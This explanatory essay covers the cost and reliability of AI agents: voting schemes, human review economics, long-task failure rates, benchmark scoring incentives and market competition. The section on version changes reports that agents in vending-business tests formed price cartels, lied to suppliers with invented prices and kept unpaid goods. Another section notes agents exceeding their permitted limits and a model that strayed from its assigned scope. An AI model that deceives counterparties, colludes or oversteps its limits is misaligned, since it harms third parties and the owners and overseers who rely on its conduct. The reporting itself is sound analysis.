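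At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answer, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time. The vote also did worse than the best model partly because weak models outvoted a strong one, which an owner could reduce by giving more weight to models with better records. Still, the vote shows that adding models can cost more and give a worse result than choosing one good model.

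### A million steps without an error

Voting works far better when each vote covers a very small piece of work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs, one at a time, between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had failed beyond five or six discs.

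The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The prompt contained the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the new position. Their software kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the right answer wins with probability

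$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

If the model errs on one move in 1,000, then without voting it has practically no chance of finishing. Requiring a lead of two votes gives it about a 35% chance of getting through all the moves, and requiring a lead of three gives it a 99.9% chance. The researchers used a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

The run used a little over three model calls per move. A task a thousand times longer would need a lead of four instead of three. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reliability improves with little extra computation, which Barak had found missing in 2023. This improvement comes from the software around the model, as Marcus would expect, and it didn't need a strong model. Meyerson and colleagues calculated that a more expensive reasoning model would have raised the cost of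 the run even if the model never erred.

Splitting the work into small steps is essential. Under the paper's formula, with a 1% error rate per move, making 100 moves per call would roughly double the total cost, and making 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000. Long answers are rarely entirely correct, so the software would have to collect a huge number of them before enough matched.

Even here, the errors were not fully independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the fragments of text a model writes in) were wrong about 10% of the time, because a model whose reasoning had gone wrong tended to keep writing without making progress. The software discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted instead of trying to repair them. This hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

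One move needed 18 votes. In its sample answers, two of the three competing candidates contained the same illegal move, apparently because the model had read one stack of discs upside down. They counted as different answers only because the model had written the resulting positions differently. If the positions had matched, the votes for both would have gone to a single wrong answer.

### What the puzzle leaves out

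The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The strategy is already known, every step has the same form, and the information needed to choose the next move fits in a few lines. Each position has only one right move, so a program can compare votes exactly. The error rate per move stayed nearly constant as the researchers added discs, and they could measure it in advance because they knew all the answers.

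Most office work has few of these features. To prepare a contract, an agent has to decide what the steps are, work out which earlier emails matter to each one and choose among several acceptable wordings. Some steps are also much harder than others, and one bad step can undo the benefit of voting on the rest. If the model is right 40% of the time on a single step and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, voting until one answer leads by three votes picks the right answer 23% of the time. Requiring a ten-vote lead cuts that to under 2%, so paying for more votes makes the whole task less likely to succeed.

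Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, such as finding the strategy, and they call it an open question whether any important problems cannot be broken up this way. In a preliminary experiment, they let agents propose and vote on how to divide multiplication problems. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of the six-digit ones. But multiplication problems divide neatly and always have one right answer.

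They also point out that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi at almost no cost. When a job's steps are this regular, a company may do better to have an agent write such a program once than to run millions of votes. The voting method is most valuable for work that divides into small steps that still need a language model, such as extracting the same five facts from thousands of differently worded claims forms.

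### When leaving an agent alone pays

The simple break-even rule, which weighs the saving on each task against the expected cost of failures, leaves out running costs and review. If a success is worth *V*, an error causes a loss *L*, and each run costs *c*, an unattended agent pays when

$$pV-(1-p)L-c>0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{L+c}{V+L}$$

With *V* = $20, *L* = $500 and *c* = $1, the agent has to succeed at least 96.3% of the time to break even. If an error costs only $5, the threshold falls to 24%. An agent that is right half the time would then make money, even though most people would call it unreliable.

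Now take the $500 errors and an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. Unattended, it loses $33 a task. Suppose a person reviews each result for $4, or four minutes at $60 an hour, and catches 95% of the errors. Treat a caught error as worth nothing, and assume the reviewer never rejects correct work. The average result per task is

$$0.9\times\$20-0.1\times0.05\times\$500-\$1-\$4=\$10.50$$

Review turns a loss of $33 into a gain of $10.50 without any change to the agent. It also lowers the success rate needed to break even from 96.3% to 67%.

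An agent that is between 96.3% and 99.2% reliable makes money unattended but makes more with a reviewer. Removing the reviewer saves $4 a task but adds an average of (1 − *p*) × 0.95 × $500 in error costs, and the saving is larger only when the agent is more than 99.2% reliable. If each error cost $5 instead of $500, the reviewer would be worth paying only if the agent failed more than 84% of the time.

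The result depends heavily on the reviewer. The 90% agent breaks even if the reviewer catches 74% of errors, but goes back to losing $7 a task if the reviewer catches only 60%. A reviewer who sees one mistake in a thousand results may well be less attentive than one who sees one in ten, so the catch rate could fall as the agent improves. The $4 price also assumes the reviewer has plenty of work. Someone who has to be available all day costs nearly as much for ten cases as for a hundred, so going from no human involvement to a little can be the most expensive step.

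The loss *L* is an average, and rare disasters can dominate it. If one error in 10,000 costs $5 million, that alone adds $500 to *L*. A company with records of 1,000 errors would probably have seen none of these and would think its agent was safe to leave alone. If nobody can put a limit on the worst loss, the formula gives no threshold, and the owner has to restrict what the agent can do, for example by capping the size of its payments.

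### Long tasks and the cost of starting again

For long tasks, the cost of failed attempts can grow faster than the value of the work. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator, estimates this from Ord's half-life model and Hamilton's Weibull alternative, in which the hazard falls. Its default agent takes 80 steps for each hour that the task would take a person, at $0.22 a step, and has a 50% horizon of five hours. The person costs $150 an hour. The expected number of attempts is one divided by the chance of success, so the cost of a success under constant hazard is

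$$\$17.60\times t\times 2^{t/5}$$

for a task of *t* hours. The Weibull column uses the calculator's default shape of 0.7.

| Length of task | Person | Agent, constant hazard | Agent, Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $1,200 | $427 | $369 |
| 16 hours | $2,400 | $2,588 | $1,346 |
| 40 hours | $6,000 | $180,000 | $13,700 |
| 80 hours | $12,000 | $92 million | $176,000 |

On these assumptions, agents are cheap for tasks that take a day but far too expensive for tasks that take a month. Cheaper computing would do little to change this. Halving the price of a step halves each figure, while doubling the horizon to ten hours cuts the constant-hazard cost of a 40-hour task from $180,000 to about $11,000.

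The table is already out of date for leading models because the horizon has more than doubled since those defaults were set. With the 12-hour horizon METR found for Claude Opus 4.6 and the same price per step, the 40-hour task costs about $7,100 under constant hazard and $3,500 under the Weibull curve, which is less than the person costs.

These figures also leave out the cost of human review, which the calculator sets to zero by default. If checking each attempt takes a person 20% of the time needed to do the task, review costs $30 per hour of task length, more than the $17.60 for the agent itself. Under the Weibull curve, the five-hour agent's 40-hour task then costs $37,000 instead of $13,700. If review takes a fraction *f* of the time a person would need to do the task, an agent that succeeds less often than *f* wastes more human time than it saves, even if computing is free, so the agent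 in this example must succeed at least 20% of the time.

Two further assumptions matter more than the prices. The first is that a failed agent always runs to the end and then starts over. Suppose the owner instead divides the 40 hours into one-hour pieces, checks each one and repeats only those that fail.

| Method for the 40-hour task, five-hour horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
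| One long run, free check at the end | $180,000 | $13,700 |
| One long run, 20% review | $487,000 | $37,200 |
| One-hour pieces, free checks | $809 | $881 |
| One-hour pieces, 20% review | $2,187 | $2,384 |

For pieces like these, the agent costs less than the person even when a person reviews all its work. The rapid growth in the first table comes from discarding good work along with bad. The owner can avoid it if the task divides cleanly and each check catches the errors in its own piece. In architecture or research, an early mistake may show up only at the end, in which case the first row is more accurate.

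The main reason to split a long task is that the owner can repeat one piece without repeating the rest. Without repeats, the Weibull curve suggests that splitting is harmful, because each fresh agent starts again at the high initial hazard. The chance that 40 one-hour pieces all succeed at the first try is about 0.01%, compared with 5% for one long run. This comparison assumes that the hazard falls during a run, but the same curve could come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

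A mixture of easy and hard tasks would violate the second assumption, that each new attempt has the same average chance of success as the first. In the earlier example, half the tasks have a half-life of ten hours and half have one of 30 minutes. If the tasks take eight hours, the agent succeeds on 57% of attempts at the easy ones and almost never on the hard ones, for an average of 29%. The calculator's formula would predict three or four attempts per success, but the easy tasks would take fewer than two on average and the hard ones about 65,000. GPT-5's repeated failures on some of METR's tasks suggest that this problem occurs in practice.

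An owner can limit the damage by stopping retries early. After three failures, a task from that mixture has a 93% chance of being one of the hard ones, so it makes sense to pass it to a person. The estimates are therefore too pessimistic about tasks that divide into checkable pieces and too optimistic about retrying tasks that the agent can't do.

### When reliability has a price

For some work, the owner of a system can simply buy more reliability. The agent has to succeed reasonably often on every piece of the work, and either its output can be checked dependably or its errors differ from run to run. Cutting the failure rate tenfold then takes a few more votes or retries, and the owner can compare their cost with the losses they prevent. Data extraction and code with thorough tests often come close to meeting these conditions.

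Retries don't help with tasks a model has no chance of solving. By Cotra's count, Opus 4.6 solved ten of METR's longest software tasks only occasionally and five never. With enough retries and a perfect way to check the results, it would solve the ten reliably, but the other five would need a more capable model, unless Opus 4.6 can solve some of them very rarely.

Mistakes in the instructions also limit reliability. If a manager asks an agent to pay every invoice from a supplier and forgets that one is in dispute, every copy of the agent will work from the same incomplete request, and the copies may vote unanimously to pay it. A colleague in accounts might remember the dispute and stop the payment. The procedures Karnofsky described work partly because the people involved know different things, so a second copy of a model with the same information is a poor substitute for a second person.

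An owner can tell which case applies by running a sample of real tasks several times and having someone examine the failures. If different runs fail on different tasks, more runs will help. If the same tasks fail in the same way every time, the money is better spent on a check that uses other information, such as a bank record, a test of the finished program or a call to the customer.

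## Is long-run stability neglected in favour of optimisation?

The right mix of retries, votes and outside checks makes an agent dependable for one month's tasks, with one version of the model and one set of tools. Some critics think the AI industry pays too little attention to whether agents stay dependable as these change. *The paradox of brittle*, a blog post about business in general, gives the popular form of the argument. It argues that firms that fully optimise a system early outcompete those that leave some slack, but crash when the world changes.

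Applied to AI, the claim is that developers put too much effort into raising measured scores (optimisation) and too little into keeping performance steady over time (long-run stability). "Too little" has to mean less than the people who rely on these systems would choose if they understood the risks. Stability itself can mean at least four things:

- **Within one run:** an agent that manages a shop's stock for six months still does it properly in the sixth.
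- **Across versions:** work that came out right under the old model still comes out right under its replacement.
- **As the surroundings change:** the agent copes when a supplier redesigns its order form or a database doubles in size.
- **In the organisation:** the firm can carry on if the agent fails or its developer withdraws it.

"Neglected" is just as vague. It could mean that developers do not measure a kind of stability, that they measure it but gain nothing by improving it because rankings and sales depend on something else, or that they spend little money and staff time on it. A new benchmark would address only the first problem.

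### Forests and firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle have a well-known theory of why optimisation can make a system fragile. They argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that systems tuned for high performance withstand the disturbances their designers planned for, but become extremely sensitive to design flaws and to disturbances nobody planned for.

The example is an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each of which holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one square, and the fire burns every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. With random planting, the yield peaks when about 59% of the squares have trees. Beyond that, most of the trees form one connected mass, and a single spark can destroy it. A planner who chooses where to leave firebreaks can get yields above 90%. The best plans put most of the firebreaks where sparks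 usually land and leave large unbroken blocks of trees where sparks are rare.

These plans fail badly if sparks start landing somewhere else. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a version of the model mathematically. If sparks land in a part of the forest with probability density *p*, the best size for the blocks of trees there is

$$s \propto p^{-2/3}$$

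Suppose 99% of sparks land in the northern half of a forest and 1% in the southern half. Southern blocks should then be 99^(2/3), or about 21, times as large as northern ones. If northern blocks cover one acre, the average fire burns the following areas.

| Plan | Sparks land as expected | Sparks become equally common in both halves |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks tuned to the forecast | 1.2 acres | 11.2 acres |
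| Equal blocks, same length of firebreak | 2.7 acres | 2.7 acres |

The tuned forest loses less than half as much while the forecast holds, and about four times as much when it fails.

Newman and colleagues also found that, even when the forecast is right, a planner who maximises the average yield accepts an occasional disastrous fire. A planner who gives extra weight to large losses can rule out losing the whole forest, and in their simulation this cut the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.888. They warn that the reduction could be larger in other systems.

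Carlson and Doyle say that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system", and it fits AI only in part. Developers direct limited training resources at the kinds of request they expect, much as the planner puts firebreaks where fires are expected. But a firebreak in the north doesn't protect the south, whereas training a model on one kind of task often makes it better at others.

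To show that tuning has made a model fragile, a tester would need to find that a more heavily tuned model does better than a less tuned one on expected tasks but worse on unexpected ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's performance fell steeply when everyday hazards appeared in its apps, which shows that it is fragile but not that a less optimised model would have held up better.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a different theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system will eventually have serious accidents if it is both complex, so that its parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't foresee, and tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anybody can step in. He called these accidents "normal" and thought they would happen even if every part was well made and the staff were competent. Extra safety devices don't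 always help, because they add more parts that can interact.

A firm could easily build such a system out of AI agents. Suppose one agent misreads a delivery date, a second cuts prices to clear stock that hasn't arrived, and a third pays a supplier extra to replace what the second sold. Each acts sensibly on the information it has. The agents could do all this in a minute, while people doing the same jobs would take days, and one of them would probably ask a question.

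In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) uses Perrow's theory to argue that firms and governments should plan for recurring AI accidents and subtract their cost from the gains. This seems a sounder use of theory than the forest analogy, because Perrow wrote about whole organisations and the technology they run. But tight coupling is partly a choice, since a firm can hold payments overnight, cap their size or have someone approve them.

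The theory also doesn't predict how often accidents will happen. Flying is complex and leaves little time to correct mistakes, yet US regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. The regulators also require flight-critical software to run identically every time, a standard no current language-model agent meets.

### A year with a vending machine

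In some of the longest public tests of a single run, an agent manages a vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and charged it $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings, while a second agent did the physical work. Each of these jobs is easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it looked up.

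Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, but its worst run ended with only $476. The one person who tried the task reached $844. Six of the nine models had at least one run in which they sold nothing.

Most of these runs went wrong in the same way. On the morning a delivery was due, the agent told its helper to fill the machine hours before the goods arrived, and the helper reported an error. Waiting a day would have fixed it, but the agents went off on tangents and rarely recovered. In one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and wrote to the FBI about it. In its worst run, o3-mini began to describe its tool calls in words instead of making them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages.

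Backlund and Petersson doubt that the length of the history explains these collapses. On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled up, and a smaller model did worse when they gave it more memory. This is decent evidence that long text wasn't confusing the agents, but it doesn't rule out forgetting, since a full memory drops its oldest contents.

Andon Labs, which Backlund and Petersson founded, has since released a harder test, *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent runs the business for a simulated year and must deal with suppliers who overcharge or go bankrupt, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,515, plus or minus $1,074. Astra's runs typically differ from their average by about 7% if that margin is a standard deviation, or by about 15% if it is a standard error over five runs. Sonnet's worst run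 in 2025 was 79% below its average. Andon Labs added better tools for notes and reminders, so the improvement isn't all due to the models, but the best ones now work at a steady rate all year with no sign of decline.

The agents still earn far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times Astra's balance. No person has been shown to earn that much, but if the estimate is roughly right, the leading agent's main problem is now earning too little rather than breaking down, and that looks more like a shortage of capability. An earlier model, GPT-5.1, provides an example of this shortage. It bought cans of soda for $2.40 each and once paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize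 Profits*.

Agents also have trouble when the job gets bigger. In *AutoVend* (2026), one agent manages 20 machines that share a warehouse, and every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a rule-based program for controlling stock.

The vending results count against the view that stability and optimisation are opposites. Once a test scored agents on a whole year, the leading models were the ones that stayed steady for a year. The forest model would predict this, since optimising a system protects it against the disturbances its target includes. It is therefore more useful to ask which disturbances the targets leave out than whether optimisation neglects stability in general.

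### When there is more to read

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) tested agents on 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. They kept the instructions the same but increased the material an agent had to read from 8,000 tokens to 256,000. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96% to 14.7%.

*AI's Reliability Gap* lists this result among its evidence that agents are unreliable. But an agent that processes 32 times as much material has 32 times as many chances to make a mistake. The third column below shows how Claude would perform if its chance of error per 8,000 tokens stayed constant.

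| Material to read | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude, if errors only added up | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 96% | 96% | 72% |
| 32,000 | 84% | 85% | 60% |
| 64,000 | 65% | 72% | 52% |
| 128,000 | 34% | 52% | 39% |
| 256,000 | 15% | 27% | 21% |

Up to 32,000 tokens, accumulating errors are enough to explain the decline. Beyond that, Claude does worse than these errors would explain, probably in part because its context window holds only 200,000 tokens. At the 128,000 level, Claude's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, so the software had to discard the oldest text and Claude had to look things up again. GPT-5.2, whose window is twice as large, starts far behind Claude but ends ahead.

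The table therefore shows the reversal that the forest model predicts, but window size explains it more simply than tuning does. Zeng and colleagues' published averages hide the effect, because Claude's average of 68.1% seems to leave out the longest setting. Including that setting lowers the average to 60.5%.

Agents also made errors with long material that they rarely made with short material. One agent, which had to find every product in a shop that met certain criteria, read the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no matches and stopped. Another correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later wrote it down as 2.46.

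Better software recovered some of the loss. GPT-5.2's success at 128,000 tokens rose from 39% to 49% when agents could write a short program that called the tools and returned only the final result. Claude's rose from 34% to 49% with Anthropic's version of this feature. Running Claude in Anthropic's general agent scaffold lowered its score to 27%, partly because it launched helpers without giving them the tools they needed. These figures date from February 2026, and both companies have released much stronger models since.

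Missing information can do even more damage than extra information. *AI's Reliability Gap* also describes Human-in-Loop-Bench, a set of programming and database tasks with necessary details removed. Models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks at least once in three attempts when given all the details, but only 4% to 24% when they had to notice what was missing and ask for it. An agent in a real office will face this problem whenever a colleague changes a procedure and forgets to write the change down.

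### When the version changes

A new model usually scores higher on average than the old one, but the average can hide tasks that only the old one could do. Suppose the owner of Agent A has delegated exactly the 80 tasks out of 100 that it always solves. A new version always solves 85, but only 75 of the original 80. Accuracy has risen by five points, while the success rate on the delegated tasks has dropped from 100% to 94%. Owners can keep using the old version until they have tested the new one on their own tasks, but only as long as the developer offers it.

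A model's conduct can also change from one version to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares new models with their predecessors, both when they run a vending machine alone and when they compete with other agents at the same location.

| | Average balance, alone | Conduct Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
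| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Considered collusion about 30 times and never took part, but lied to suppliers |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one case, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the previous one had charged the resulting lower prices.

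Opus 5.5's lower balance may be chance, since the gap of $1,947 is smaller than the margin of $2,094 on Opus 5's average. The change in conduct is harder to dismiss. A shop owner might well switch from Astra to Sol, because Sol earns 93% as much for about an eighth of the fees. The owner couldn't tell from the earnings that Sol lies to suppliers. The test instructions tell the model that it will be judged solely on its bank balance, a target that leaves out honesty. A firm that cares about honesty would have to test for it again each time it changed models.

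### What the scoring rewards

Developers can measure stability and still have little reason to improve it. The clearest account of how this happens concerns a different weakness, language models' tendency to state falsehoods confidently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks encourage models to guess. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and an admission of doubt both earn nothing, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

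Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions. Both can reliably answer 600 of them, and a guess on any of the other 400 has a 20% chance of being right. On those 400, one model always guesses and the other outputs "I don't know".

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Usual score | Score if each wrong answer costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 680 | 320 | 0 | 680 | −280 |
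| Admits doubt | 600 | 0 | 400 | 600 | 600 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that is wrong 320 times ranks above the one that is never wrong. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling models in advance how sure they should be before answering, and setting the penalty to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and answering pays only when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0 \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>t$$

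When *t* is 75%, the penalty is three points, as in the table. They wanted the main benchmarks to score answers this way. They thought separate hallucination tests wouldn't be enough, because developers would still gain more from guessing on all the other benchmarks.

Consistency has the same problem. Raising the success rate on one task by ten percentage points adds the same amount to accuracy whether the task goes from 10% to 20% or from 90% to 100%. But pass^4, the chance that all four attempts succeed, rises by 0.15 points in the first case and by 34 in the second. A developer ranked on accuracy has no reason to prefer the second improvement, even though an owner who wants to run the agent unattended would much rather have it.

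Averages can also reward gambling. A vending agent that earned $12,000 in each of four runs and ended the fifth with $100 would average $9,620, ahead of one that earned $9,000 every time. Andon Labs lets readers of its leaderboard switch to the geometric mean, which multiplies the results together instead of adding them. The erratic agent's score would then fall to about $4,600, while the steady one's would stay at $9,000. This has roughly the same effect for agents as giving extra weight to large losses had for the forest, but the ranking in Andon Labs' own posts uses the ordinary average.

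Scores can also leave out side effects. In SusVibes, a test of programming agents described in *AI's Reliability Gap*, the leading entry wrote working code for 72.6% of tasks but met the security standard on only 29%. A benchmark that checked only whether the code worked would also have given credit for working but insecure code.

Developers need to keep customers as well as score well on benchmarks, and an agent that damages a customer's business can hurt its developer far more than losing a few points on a leaderboard. The better calibration of recent models also suggests that developers have worked on the problem despite the incentive to guess. But customers are less likely to punish failures that are rare or hard to notice, and those failures matter most for long-run stability.

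### The pauses of 2026

The strongest evidence against the claim that long-run stability is neglected is that AI companies delayed their own work in 2026, when time was probably what they least wanted to lose. After incidents in which its agents exceeded their permitted limits, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September it went further and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

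OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was given in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). This is a direct example of a company holding back a capable model because it wasn't dependable enough.

Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

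This record is strong evidence that the companies care whether their systems behave, but most of it concerns keeping agents within their limits, which is only one part of stability. No company shelved a model because its results on the same task varied from day to day, or because it had lost a few of its predecessor's skills. Even the word "reliability" in Anthropic's announcement may not refer to agents, because software companies often use it to mean keeping a service online.

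The timing also matters, because OpenAI acted after its agents had caused trouble. Carlson and Doyle suggest that a forest planner could estimate where sparks will land from the record of past fires, and a company that responds to incidents does much the same. It will be well protected against failures it has already seen, but its protection against new ones depends on how widely it looked for causes, which outsiders can't judge from the length of a pause.

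### Which versions of the claim hold up

Andon Labs has measured stability over long runs since early 2025, and stability in changing surroundings is increasingly measured too. The claim that nobody measures stability would have been fair a few years ago, but is now more justified for new versions of a model than for either of these. Developers compare average scores at every release, but averages don't show which tasks got worse, which is what someone who has delegated a job to the model needs to know.

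The complaint about rewards is stronger. Many of the best-known benchmarks still report the average of single attempts, with no penalty for confident mistakes, so a developer can climb the rankings without making its model more consistent. The pauses show that companies do respond to severe failures, but a model that is merely erratic does its developer much less harm. This version of the claim could quickly become false, because a change in how the main benchmarks are scored would be enough.

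There is too little evidence to say whether stability is underfunded. Moving 150 engineers is a real commitment, but judging whether it is enough would require knowing how many people work on raising scores. Some work, such as training a model to notice its own mistakes, serves both aims and could not be neatly divided between them in a budget.

The stability of the organisations that use AI has probably received the least attention, partly because no test of a model can measure it. A developer can retire a model, and a government can cut off access to one, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5. If the software company that He and colleagues studied lost its agents, its programmers would have to maintain a lot of code that no colleague had reviewed. A firm can test how well it would cope by switching its agents off for a day and seeing how much of the work still gets done.

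## Who keeps a lasting advantage

Developers will put more effort into dependability if it wins them customers whom competitors can't easily take away. People hold four main views on who will keep an advantage in AI. Some expect the developer with the most capable model to extend its lead, because its AI will speed up its own research. Others expect the advantage to go to whoever makes AI dependable in use, whether or not they build models. Sceptics think no model developer will stay ahead for long, because rivals copy quickly and prices fall. Brian Jackson of the research organisation RAND argues that the firms and nations that best absorb AI accidents could overtake the early leaders.

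### The developer with the best model

An AI that does research helps its developer build the next one. If that help is large, the company with the best model also improves fastest. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, describe a similar expectation among governments, that the first state to reach AGI will gain an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage". They think the race this encourages is itself a serious risk. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a developer can also profit from its best AI without selling it, by using it internally, for example to target advertisements better.

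Faster research can widen the leader's advantage in capability without lengthening its lead in time. A rival that follows the same path six months later also gets the same help from its own AI six months later, so it stays six months behind. With that lead, the leader's time horizon is 1.9 times the rival's if horizons double every 196 days, the rate METR measured since 2019, and 4.2 times if they double every 89 days, the rate since 2024. To make the gap permanent, the leader has to use the six months to do something the rival can't repeat later, such as buying up scarce chips.

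So far, leads have been short. In METR's table of time horizons, Anthropic had the longest in February 2025, OpenAI led from April, and Anthropic led again from November. In late 2026, Claude models led on long computer tasks and office projects, while GPT-6 Astra led on everyday personal tasks and running a simulated vending business.

Public tests could understate a company's lead, since it may have a stronger unreleased model, as OpenAI did with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a model that is too unreliable to release earns no revenue from customers, and it is also risky to use in the company's own research. OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The advantage a company gets from using AI to speed up its AI research therefore depends partly on reliability, at least where mistakes in experiments are hard to notice.

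### When rivals catch up

If two models do a job equally well, buyers will choose the cheaper one. Each developer then has a reason to undercut the other until the price barely covers the cost of running the model, which leaves nothing to pay for training it. Open-weight models push prices down further because their developers publish the weights, so any company with enough computers can sell access to them. The profits then go to chipmakers, to firms that build products on top of models, or to customers through lower prices.

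CNAS finds that the market for models is fairly concentrated today but that its future is very uncertain. It leaves open how demand will divide between open-weight and closed models, and how much of the market "good enough" AI will capture.

Some results described earlier suggest that the price of a given level of capability falls quickly. Claude Opus 5 at its lowest effort roughly matched Opus 4.8 at its highest on long computer tasks, and GPT-6 Sol earned nearly as much as GPT-6 Astra from a vending machine for far lower fees. But each result compares models from the same company, so neither shows that rivals have forced prices down.

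Anthropic's accounts are a more direct test, because a company selling a commodity should struggle to charge more than the product costs to run. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. US rules require an audit of annual accounts in such a filing but not half-year accounts, so the half-year figures in the last column are probably unaudited.

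| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $41 million | $386 million | $4.6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Operating loss | $551 million | $3.0 billion | $8.1 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $13.44 | $7.72 | $1.76 | $0.04 |

*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. About $72 billion of that loss is a non-cash charge that arose because the company's valuation went up, and this charge has little to do with the business of selling AI.

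Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, and its computing costs grew far more slowly. Computing costs were 55% of revenue, so competition had not yet pushed prices down to the cost of running the models. But after paying its other operating costs, including staff and research, Anthropic made no operating profit. The filing also gives an "adjusted" operating profit of $1.6 billion, which leaves out about $2.3 billion of costs. Companies choose such adjustments themselves, and Anthropic had an incentive to report a profit because it was trying to sell shares.

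The advantage is too new for the accounts to show whether it will last. About 98% of the revenue Anthropic earned between 2023 and June 2026 came in the last 18 months of that period. Investors also seem unsure. Some cut their estimate of the company's value from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

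### What four points of quality are worth

Whether a cheaper model is good enough depends partly on how many steps have to go right. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, gave economists the standard model of this. He named it after the seals in the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made that one malfunction. If a process has *n* tasks, expected output is

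$$E(y)=k^{\alpha}\,(q_1 q_2\cdots q_n)\,nB$$

Here *k* is the capital used, such as machines, and α sets how much capital matters. *B* is output per worker with one unit of capital when everything goes perfectly. Each *q* is the average share of the product's full value that survives one task. The *q*s multiply, as the success rates of single steps do in the simple rule of compounding errors.

If each of ten steps is done at 95% quality, the product keeps about 60% of its full value. At 99%, it keeps about 90%. The improvement therefore raises output by about half with no extra workers or machines, but on a one-step job it adds only about 4%. By this reasoning, cheap models should take over short jobs first, and buyers should keep paying for quality on long ones.

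Because the reliabilities of a product's steps multiply, a better worker or AI is also worth more to a firm whose other steps are already reliable. Suppose a finished product is worth $1 million, and a better worker or AI would raise the reliability of one of its ten steps from 95% to 99%. A firm whose other nine steps are at 99% gains about $36,500, while a firm whose other steps are at 95% gains about $25,200. The more reliable firm can outbid the other, so the best workers end up together. Kremer used this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at local banks. If AI follows the same pattern, the most reliable systems will go to firms that are already reliable, and the gap between firms will grow.

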